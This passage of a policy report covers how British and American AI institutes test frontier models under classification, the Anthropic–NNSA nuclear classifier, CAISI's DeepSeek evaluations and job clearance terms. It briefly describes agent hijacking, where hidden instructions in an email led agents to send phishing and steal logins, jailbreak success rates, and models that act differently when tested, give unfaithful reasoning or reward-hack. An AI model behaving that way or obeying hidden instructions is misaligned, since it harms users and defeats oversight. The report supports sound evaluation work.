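To decide what to measure, specialists with access to intelligence first work out which part of an attack or weapons programme is hardest for the people likely to attempt it, because help with that part matters most. Uncleared researchers may receive the resulting list of skills but not the evidence behind it, such as what real attackers have tried and where they got stuck, so they cannot tell a well-supported item from a guess. If the list is out of date, they may spend months building a careful test of the wrong skill.

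Engineers then build the software that runs the test. It loads the model, gives it tools, sends it the questions, records the answers and calculates the scores. A NIST job advert for someone to evaluate biological AI models describes much of this work. The person would adapt models, build the testing software, choose reference data and measure statistical uncertainty, working with biologists and policy specialists. The job requires a suitability check, a drug test and a financial disclosure, but the advert doesn't mention a security clearance.

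The engineers have to guess what their software will need to handle when it runs the secret questions. If they limit answers to 1,000 words because their practice questions need only 300, the software will cut off the answer to a sensitive question that calls for a long plan. The scorer will mark that answer as incomplete, and the model will look less dangerous than it is. The cleared specialist who sees the answer may not know that the software cut it off.

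The engineers need unclassified stand-ins to use as practice questions. These tasks require similar skills but leave out the dangerous content. A chemistry test might ask about an industrial compound instead of a weapon, and a cyber test might use a mock company network. Uncleared staff can use the stand-ins to find faults in the software and compare models quickly. The stand-ins can also be useful tests in their own right.

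DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, illustrates what an unclassified test can measure. Scale AI developed it in partnership with the American institute, which chose the subject, and released the results in October 2026. Experts selected the questions, and doctoral-level reviewers checked them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that about 30 frontier models answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly on average, and that the best model answered about 67% correctly. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. Even when the models identified that an answer could be used for harm, they usually gave it.

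Scale AI keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, rather than to protect a weapons secret. An uncleared researcher can work with private questions under a confidentiality agreement but cannot work with classified ones, and so does not know how well scores on unclassified stand-ins predict scores on the classified test. A model trained on chemistry textbooks might do well on questions about an industrial compound but fail on the rare step that matters for a weapon. Cleared staff could check by giving several models both sets of questions, but agreement between the scores of five or six models would be weak evidence that they would agree for another model.

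Cleared specialists do the sensitive testing in a secure facility, where they write the questions, run the model and score the answers. The model must first be transferred to the facility, and Biden asked the Energy Department to develop technical and legal means of doing this quickly and securely. He also asked for automated tests and an interface for people to probe the models by hand. NIST explained in its May 2026 announcement that developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can also see what the safeguards would normally block.

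The uncleared researcher sees none of the questions, answers or records of what the model did, which is where a machine learning specialist would normally look for mistakes. A simple score may not show whether the model failed because it lacked the knowledge, refused, misread the format or could not open a tool. AISI's tests of whether models help with crime partly address this problem by scoring refusals separately from useless answers.

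Without AI specialists, testers may also underestimate what a model can do. The AI Security Institute found that automated tests often miss the limit of a model's abilities, so it forms teams with both cyber and AI expertise and lets them probe the model freely, which better imitates a sophisticated attacker. If the AI specialists cannot enter the secure room, the cyber experts have to draw out the model's abilities on their own, and they may conclude that it is harmless when a skilled user could have got much more out of it.

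Finally, the cleared staff send everyone else a reduced result, perhaps a single score, a level of concern or a list of topics the developer should block. The uncleared team does not learn which questions the model got right or how close it came on the others, and may not learn how many questions there were. Suppose one model scores 40% and its successor 50%. On 600 questions, the standard error of that ten-point gap is about three points, so the improvement is probably real. On 20 questions, it is about 16 points, and the gap could easily be chance. A team that sees only the two percentages cannot distinguish these cases, and may raise a false alarm or ignore a real change.

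One remedy is to clear a few of the engineers who built the software, so that someone in the secure room can read the records and fix the faults. Citizenship and residence rules limit which engineers can be cleared, more tightly in the United States than in Britain.

### The nuclear-risk classifier

The best-documented example of work spanning classified and unclassified settings is a joint project between Anthropic and the NNSA. It began in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum, when NNSA specialists started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company had released publicly in March. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests took place in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been in one before. The findings have remained secret.

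After about a year, the two organisations moved from finding risks to building a defence against them. They wanted a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic had to build it for its own product, but the people who knew how to recognise a worrying conversation worked at the NNSA and the national laboratories.

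According to Anthropic, the NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to use it, and supplied some example prompts. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. They used the examples to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them. They then sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and the two sides repeated the process.

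Artificial prompts let the NNSA keep its secret red-teaming findings, and Anthropic its real customers' conversations, to themselves. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts and that a company spokesperson gave users' privacy as the reason for using them. Anthropic found the limits on sharing information harder to deal with than the engineering.

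Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (21 August 2025) reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Those three figures give the rough share of test prompts that were worrying. There were no false alarms, so every error was a miss. The classifier missed 5.2% of the worrying prompts, and those misses were 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of all prompts were worrying (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a set of 300, that is about 219 worrying prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and about 81 harmless ones.

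The classifier flagged none of the 81 harmless prompts, which is encouraging but does not rule out a troublesome rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still pass all 81 about one time in twelve. Dangerous requests are also much rarer in real conversations than they were in the test. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were worrying, a classifier with the same detection rate and a 3% false-alarm rate would catch about 95 of them and also flag about 3,000 harmless conversations.

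Secrecy also limits what the 94.8% detection rate shows. Anthropic's teams built the classifier from a list the NNSA could share and tested it on prompts modelled on the NNSA's examples, so the rate measures how well the classifier recognises that kind of request. It is weak evidence of how well the classifier detects requests that look dangerous only to someone who knows the classified facts. NNSA staff could look for such gaps when they checked the results, but classification limited how much they could explain to Anthropic.

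Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real Claude conversations, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. It also raised false alarms when events in the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly identified these conversations as discussions of the news. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rate for real conversations.

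## 2025: new names and a narrower remit

Both institutes got new names and new official purposes in the first half of 2025. On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On 3 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 23 July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which included 17 tasks for CAISI.

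The table compares what each government asked its institute to study before and after the renaming. The British entries come from DSIT's 2023 founding paper, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and a speech Kyle gave the same day. The American entries come from Biden's October 2024 memorandum and the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

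| Subject | AISI in 2023 | AISI from February 2025 | US AI Safety Institute in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attack | Included | Named first | Unclassified tests | Named as "demonstrable risks" |
| Loss of human control over AI | Included | Included | Included | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Included | Not named |
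| Foreign models | No separate task | Test models from any country | No separate task | Assess "adversary" systems |

### Britain drops bias and adds crime

When it launched AISI in November 2023, the UK government promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances. DSIT also suggested that AISI might build tools to check training data for bias, and platforms to let the public contribute to training models.

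Kyle cut this part of the remit at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He thought the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, so security and innovation went together.

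Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He said his department was still dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and through its work on the safe and responsible adoption of AI. Neither obviously comes with AISI's access to unreleased models, so Britain probably gave up the chance to have government scientists test models for bias before release.

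AISI's main addition was a criminal misuse team, set up to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The founding paper had mentioned cybercrime, but the new team also covers fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing such images. Kyle said reports of AI-generated abuse material found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year. He wanted the team to measure what models could do and also look for ways to prevent this abuse.

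Kyle also told AISI to test models from any country, whether open (free for anyone to download) or closed. He said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. This was more guarded than DSIT's 2023 promise to make AISI's work "available to the world", although DSIT had allowed for limits where sharing would be unsafe. But AISI has since published some results on foreign models. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

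Kyle said in the press release that AISI's work "won't change", and in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he described security risks as the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, still AISI's chair, agreed that security had been its focus from the start. AISI's early record supports their claim about security, but Kyle did not acknowledge in his statement to Parliament that he was removing bias and discrimination from the published remit.

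The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the AI industry, objected to AISI's partnership with Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the technology's own cyber vulnerabilities could be dangerous. Kyle had described the narrower purpose of assessing whether models could help people with dangerous science. Testing a model for weapons knowledge is different from giving it to the armed forces, and the government had committed AISI only to the testing. AI Now's concern is more persuasive as a warning about where regular work with defence officials might lead.

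### Feared job cuts at the US AI Safety Institute

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after returning to office, but this did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute (Fortune, 2025). Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February, a year after her appointment (Insurance Journal, 2025). The following week, the administration attended an international AI summit in Paris without the institute's staff.

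On 19 February, Axios's *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 of its roughly 3,400 people. The cuts included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS programme, which subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing and research. Axios described the US AI Safety Institute as "gutted".

The people at risk were probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weak job protection. The institute was little more than a year old, so a large share of its staff probably fell into this group. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but that officials had not made a final decision on numbers.

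The plans quickly drew objections. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for policies against catastrophic AI risks, called them an "alarming threat" to the country's ability to develop responsible AI (*CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute*, 2025). Jim Secreto, a former aide to Lutnick's predecessor, told Axios (2025) that an administration wanting a new policy would still need nonpartisan technical staff to carry it out. Lawfare (2025) warned that the cuts would endanger a recruitment drive that had brought 250 AI specialists into the federal government by October 2024.

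NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, about 15% of the number in the February report. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff. By late May, the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The February reports are therefore good evidence of what officials were preparing, but not of a mass dismissal of AI testers.

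Some NIST staff also left voluntarily. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the chief of its Computer Security Division left in the spring, along with two of his group leaders and about ten colleagues. Their division was separate from the AI institute, so the departures show the pressure on NIST as a whole but give little indication of how many AI testers it lost.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

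Before the US AI Safety Institute was renamed, NIST issued new terms to outside scientists who worked with it, according to a Wired article that EMEA Tribune republished as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped references to tools for tracing the origin of content and labelling AI-generated material.

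This was a sharp break with 2024. When NIST announced the institute's first leaders, its chief AI adviser described the work as the science of "AI safety and trustworthiness". NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, as part of the same effort to promote "safe and trustworthy AI innovation for all".

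On 29 May 2025, Axios expected the new name to be the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Five days later, Lutnick announced a different name, CAISI. He accused earlier policymakers of using national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, and promised that CAISI would resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. CAISI would also assess how widely people were adopting foreign AI systems and look for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave.

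The day after the announcement, Paulo Carvao, a technology policy specialist at the Harvard Kennedy School, pointed out a contradiction in it. CAISI was supposed to ensure that AI systems met national security standards, but Lutnick also promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (Carvao, 2025). A month later, he argued that the administration had turned away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competitiveness (Carvao, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president had criticised the planned job cuts in February, was more positive and welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

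Both readings have some support in Lutnick's statement. He kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks, but he gave CAISI commercial and diplomatic aims its predecessor lacked. He also kept Biden's division between classified and unclassified work, since CAISI was to lead "unclassified evaluations" and develop methods with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. The renaming alone did not mean that all its researchers needed clearances.

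### CAISI's tasks under the AI Action Plan

The administration named CAISI in 17 recommended actions in the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), though one of them appears twice in identical words. CAISI leads some of this work and only assists with the rest:

- It leads tests of frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that know about cyber attack and about chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It also helps to keep such tests up to date.
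- It leads assessments of security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and evaluates Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.
- It joins the intelligence agencies and others in collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It also advises on an intelligence standard for AI assurance and helps to write technical standards for high-security data centres.
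- It works with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability (understanding how a model produces its answers), on keeping AI systems under control, and on making them harder to attack.
- It helps other agencies to run their own evaluations, holds meetings on testing at least twice a year, and contributes to plans for sharing information about AI threats and responding to incidents.

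Several of these tasks go beyond the unclassified role that Lutnick had described seven weeks earlier. Testing a chatbot for political censorship does not require a clearance, but collecting or distributing secret intelligence on a Chinese laboratory is difficult without one. The administration also wanted CAISI, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, but the plan proposed no change to the citizenship or clearance rules that exclude many of them.

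The plan included research on controlling AI systems, which bears directly on loss of control, and so restored part of what Lutnick had left out in June. It also moved further from the old institute's social concerns. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to manage the risks of their systems. CAISI's remit covered political bias only when it came from China.

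The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, praised the plan's attention to weapons risks, interpretability and standards. It argued in a commentary that both parties should prioritize making sure the government has the staff, expertise and legal powers to guard against such weapons.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had surprised the industry in January with a capable open model and low reported training costs. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presented the evaluation as a response to the Action Plan.

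CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, were a mix of public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their downloadable weights instead of using the company's online service. The results therefore do not cover how DeepSeek handles users' data.

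| Test | Main result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost of similar performance, on 13 benchmarks | An American model cost 35% less on average |
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as American frontier models |
| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
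| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading ones |

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards.

The cheaper model in the cost comparison was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). If it cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model, then DeepSeek's cost about 54% more, not the 35% more that MeriTalk reported. The comparison covers only one American model, so it does not show that American models were cheaper in general. The hijacking ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Twelve times a 1% rate would be 12%, a moderate problem,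 but twelve times a 5% rate would mean that 60% of attacks succeed.

Lutnick said the report proved "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's researchers, however, called the results preliminary, acknowledged methodological limitations in their measurements, and said that including a model did not imply it was better than any other, according to MeriTalk.

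One of the fiercest criticisms came from Eric Hartford, who develops "uncensored" open models and so has an interest in how governments treat them. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he accused NIST of presenting industrial policy as security research. He pointed out that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware, although its publicity might lead readers to fear them. He also complained that outsiders could not check the private benchmarks, that CAISI had left out well-known open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that nobody had tested American models for American bias.

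His complaint about open models is only partly fair, because CAISI included gpt-oss, which anyone can download. But one American open model is too few to show whether DeepSeek's safeguards were weak because it is Chinese or because it is open. His point about bias is stronger. CAISI counted only narratives favourable to the Chinese Communist Party, as the Action Plan had asked, so its result cannot show which country's models are more politically biased overall.

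Developers cannot train their models on the questions in private benchmarks, an advantage that Hartford overlooked. CAISI's next major DeepSeek evaluation shows the difference this can make. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model looked about two months behind the best American models. On CAISI's broader set, which included private tests, it was about eight months behind, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results, so it is less likely to have picked them to embarrass DeepSeek, but outsiders still have to trust its account of the private ones.

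CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points of ability triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

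The 2026 evaluation also reversed the result on cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published this even though Lutnick had heavily emphasized the earlier finding, which is fairly good evidence that its researchers were not simply producing the answers he wanted.

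Further evaluations of Chinese models followed, including those of Moonshot's Kimi K2 in November 2025 and GLM-5.2 in July 2026. NIST reported that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open models, but noted that people who run any open model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. The 94% jailbreaking figure for DeepSeek is therefore more relevant to a company building a public chatbot than to a capable criminal who has downloaded the model.

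### How far the research changed

AISI's research changed less than its name. Before the renaming, the institute had put its research director, Chris Summerfield, in charge of work on societal impacts. Afterwards, it published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. Persuasion matters in fraud and foreign interference as well as in ordinary politics, so the study fits either name. The study is good evidence that AISI still studies AI's effects on society, but it does not show that the institute still studies discrimination.

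AISI also kept its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and on control (limiting the damage if they do not), and it hired a head of alignment in 2025. Its current mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is not limited to security risks. Kyle's speech in Munich was consistent with this work, since he warned that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". A researcher who worked on alignment in 2024 could therefore have continued after the renaming, but one who wanted to test models for racial bias would have had to do so elsewhere.

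Much of the American technical work continued too. According to NIST, staff published research on agent hijacking before the renaming, later used similar tests on DeepSeek, and described hijacking as a key area of CAISI's work about a year after the first publication. CAISI also continued its joint work with AISI, according to NIST's list of AI announcements.

CAISI's new projects show its new priorities more clearly. By December 2025 it was inviting experts to help measure foreign political bias and compare American with foreign AI, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It also wanted to study how much AI raised people's productivity, which systems users preferred, and whether common benchmarks were statistically sound. These projects need social scientists and statisticians as well as security specialists, so CAISI did not become a purely military or intelligence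 laboratory under its narrower remit.

According to NIST, by September 2026 the American body's agent security team was also studying reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its task to score well without doing what people wanted. This is a central problem in alignment research, and work on it continued even though the body's official remit no longer mentioned loss of control. None of the body's six teams listed discrimination or privacy among its activities, although Biden had assigned both to the institute in 2024.

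The institute's partners dropped the word "safety" from their names later. The international network of AI safety institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. In May 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Consortium, which helps develop guidelines and standards, the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. According to The National (2026), NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals" that included innovation and adoption. The consortium's six task groups still work on measuring and evaluating AI.

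## Who could apply: British and American job terms in 2025 and 2026

After the two institutes were renamed, the security requirements in their job adverts varied from post to post. AISI would consider applicants of almost any nationality for most of its technical posts but largely reserved its chemical and biological posts for British nationals. The American institute required every employee to be a US citizen, although several of its posts did not require a clearance.

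The table gives the main terms. For undated adverts, "online by" gives the month by which a copy had appeared on the internet.

| Institute and role | Citizenship rule | Clearance | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, lead for biological and chemical models | British nationals only | DV | Online by January 2025 |
| AISI, chemical and biological research scientist | Largely British nationals | DV | Online by October 2025 |
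| AISI, model transparency researcher | Almost any nationality | BPSS, CTC eligibility preferred | Deadline 7 June 2026 |
| AISI, cyber and autonomous systems (open invitation) | Almost any nationality | BPSS, CTC eligibility preferred | Online by July 2026 |
| AISI, biological models researcher and virologist | No explicit limit, but the form asks about five citizenships | SC before starting, then DV | Deadline 6 September 2026 |
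| AISI, misuse red team researcher | Almost any nationality | BPSS, CTC eligibility preferred | Deadline 30 September 2026 |
| CAISI, cyber offence specialist | US citizens | Current TS/SCI when applying | Online by June 2026 |
| CAISI, agent security researcher | US citizens | None listed | Online by June 2026 |
| CAISI, biological AI evaluator | US citizens | None listed | Online by June 2026 |
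| CAISI, frontier assessment researcher | US citizens | None listed | Online by September 2026 |

These adverts are good evidence of the terms on offer, but they do not show who applied, whom the institutes turned down, or how many people decided not to apply after reading the requirements. A manager may have waived a condition for an outstanding candidate, or asked a recruit to seek a clearance after joining. Some of the 2025 adverts survive only as copies on commercial recruitment sites, which may have shortened or reworded them.

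### AISI's posts with basic checks

For most research posts, AISI asked only for its usual basic check, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), but strongly preferred people who could also pass a Counter Terrorist Check (CTC).

The model transparency team recruited on these terms in AISI's mid-2026 *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert. The team studies whether people can still trust tests of AI models as the models become harder to understand. A model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, or write out reasoning that does not match how it reached its answer. Recruits would look for these problems in models' answers and internal workings. They would also review AI companies' risk assessments before the companies decided whether to release a model, and compare reasoning records that several companies share with AISI.

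Someone who has passed only basic checks could therefore see some of the industry's most commercially sensitive material. This material belongs to the companies and is not a state secret, so a foreign researcher can work on it without a clearance.

The AI Security Institute's misuse red team attacks the safeguards that are supposed to stop AI models helping with dangerous tasks. Its findings go to companies, British officials and other governments. In the *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed at the end of September 2026, the institute again asked for BPSS and encouraged people of any nationality to apply. It set the same basic terms in its open invitation to cyber specialists, although it could ask for more when it filled a particular post.

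AISI offers to sponsor visas, but it also prefers candidates who are eligible for a CTC. A CTC usually requires two years of recent UK residence, which somebody moving from Toronto or Bangalore for the job would not have. AISI has not explained how much weight the preference carries. If AISI uses it to choose between equally good finalists, foreigners who already live in Britain have an advantage over those who would have to move there.

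The AI Security Institute applies the ordinary civil service nationality rules to its policy and operations staff. An American engineer who had just arrived in London could join the model transparency team but probably not the policy team that briefs ministers on its results.

### Chemical and biological posts at AISI

AISI was already reserving some of this work for British nationals before Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025. By that January, it had advertised for someone to lead its research on specialised biological and chemical models. The post required Developed Vetting (DV) and was a reserved position, open to "UK Nationals only".

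The institute kept the DV requirement under its new name. It asked for DV in the advert *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models*, online by May 2025, and in its *Research Scientist* advert for the chemical and biological team, online by October. In the second advert, it told applicants that DV was "largely restricted to UK nationals" and that this overrode its usual openness to all nationalities.

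This explanation doesn't distinguish the long residence that DV usually requires from the ban on foreigners in reserved posts. AISI may have meant that the post was reserved, or only that few foreigners have lived in Britain long enough for DV.

Plausibly, only part of the work in the October post needed classified knowledge. The scientist would define which abilities in a model should cause concern, and would lead AISI's assessment of AI companies' own tests and safeguards. Classified knowledge of how weapons programmes succeed or fail would help with both. The scientist would also study how universities and companies use AI tools, and open sources and interviews might be enough for that. Because AISI put all these tasks into one post, a foreign specialist who could not obtain DV could not do even the study of AI use.

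In September 2026 AISI closed applications for two more posts in the team. The *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* would test AI systems that design proteins or predict the structure of molecules, and find out whether results that look good on a computer would hold up in a laboratory. The *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* would help design tests and judge whether a model's answers were scientifically meaningful or merely plausible. AISI wanted a virologist comfortable with classified constraints where necessary.

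Recruits to both posts had to obtain Security Check (SC) clearance before starting and then undergo DV. AISI offered to sponsor them, so they did not need an existing clearance. It expected them to have lived in Britain for the past five years for SC and for about ten years for DV. AISI's careers page, by contrast, gives only two or more years for SC.

AISI no longer explicitly limited these posts to British nationals. Instead, the application form asked whether candidates were citizens of a Five Eyes country (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand). AISI did not ask applicants to the model transparency team this question. It may now be willing to consider citizens of close allies for work it once reserved for Britons, but it did not explain why it asked, and it could equally use the answers to screen people out.

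The residence requirement also became less clear. In an open invitation to chemical and biological specialists, still online in November 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) required DV for every post in the team and at least five years' UK residence in the previous ten, including twelve unbroken months. The base salaries are slightly higher than in the September adverts, which suggests that AISI wrote the invitation later. The five-year minimum and the usual ten years can both be correct if a person may apply after five years but vetting staff generally prefer a longer record. AISI has not published which one counts in practice, which a foreign scientist needs to know when deciding whether to wait.

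Under the September terms, a scientist could start work with SC while waiting for DV, but would lose the job if DV failed. Under the open invitation, the appointment itself is conditional on DV, so the scientist waits longer to start, perhaps by several months, but does not have to leave a secure job before knowing the result. In both cases, anyone who later loses the clearance also loses the job.

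AISI did not offer higher pay to compensate for these restrictions. It advertised the same range, £65,000 to £145,000, for the chemical and biological posts as for model transparency, although far fewer people could apply for the chemical and biological posts. AISI also competed for people who could pass DV with other employers, including the Alan Turing Institute, which required DV eligibility for a two-year post that closed in June 2026.

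### CAISI's posts with and without clearances

CAISI's careers page lists no exceptions to NIST's citizenship rule, so the rule covers both software engineers and intelligence specialists, whether or not their work involves classified information.

CAISI set the highest clearance requirement for a specialist in cyber offence. By June 2026 it wanted someone with a current TS/SCI clearance, because the job required "immediate access to classified intelligence". The specialist would use knowledge of how real attackers find and exploit software flaws to make CAISI's tests more realistic. They would also explain the results to senior officials and coordinate the tests with other agencies.

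The post was therefore open only to people whose employer had already sponsored them for a clearance. Most such people work for the intelligence agencies, the armed forces or their contractors. This restriction let CAISI avoid a wait of several months.

The clearance requirement probably ruled out a smaller share of qualified candidates here than it would have for a machine learning post. Candidates needed experience in vulnerability research, exploit development or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), which is common among people with clearances, and they did not need experience of building AI models. But without a clearance, an excellent hacker at a private security firm could not apply, nor could someone who had tested models' hacking skills for an AI company.

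CAISI did not list a clearance for its other posts in the table. By September 2026 its frontier assessment team wanted someone to invent ways of testing AI, run machine learning experiments, follow international competition and brief officials. The recruit would also help other teams assess cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Recruits to the agent security team would attack AI agents to find their weaknesses and advise agencies on using them safely. Both posts required a suitability check, a drug test and a confidential financial disclosure.

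A post that does not require a clearance on application may still lead to one. The frontier assessment researcher might later need access to secret material, and CAISI could then sponsor a clearance.

The two countries' job terms differed most in biology. NIST listed no clearance requirement for a CAISI researcher who would test biological AI models for national security risks, while AISI required DV for very similar work. One likely reason is that the American government had given CAISI the unclassified tests and left classified ones to other agencies, so a biologist there could do a full job without classified work. AISI seems to want each member of its smaller specialist team to be able to do both classified and unclassified work.

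The positions look reversed in cyber, where AISI's open invitation required basic checks and a CAISI post required TS/SCI clearance. This comparison is weaker because the American post was partly a liaison job with the intelligence agencies, and the rest of CAISI's cyber team may have worked under easier terms.

NIST recruited for all four American posts under direct-hire authority, citing a severe shortage of candidates. This authority lets an agency hire qualified people without ranking them or giving preference to veterans, but it does not open the jobs to non-citizens. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) pointed out in a letter to NIST that more than half of America's doctorate holders in computing and mathematics in 2021 were born abroad. Many of them have become citizens, so the citizenship rule excludes a smaller share, but it still excludes a large group in a field where NIST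 already struggles to hire.

Other terms may have put off some citizens. The institute required work in person, and recruits could face a one-year trial, after which their employment would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them advanced the public interest. A researcher comparing the job with a company's offer had to consider that it might end after a year, even if the vetting went smoothly.

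### Both institutes stop advertising research posts

NIST's careers page for CAISI, updated on 30 September 2026, listed all six teams as not hiring: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. The applied systems team still took part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August. Outside that programme, even citizens with a TS/SCI clearance had no post to apply for.

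NIST did not give a reason for the pause. The teams may have been full, short of money or waiting for a decision about their future work, and a careers page doesn't show which. The pause is not evidence of a new security rule.

AISI had no open technical posts in November 2026 either, although it was advertising for a workplace technology engineer. Three of its research adverts had closed in September, so it may have been interviewing for those posts. It was still accepting expressions of interest from chemical and biological specialists.

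### The dispute over foreign researchers at NIST

A foreigner who could not become a CAISI employee might still work there as a guest researcher, paid by a university or another outside body. In early 2026 NIST seemed to be restricting this route too.

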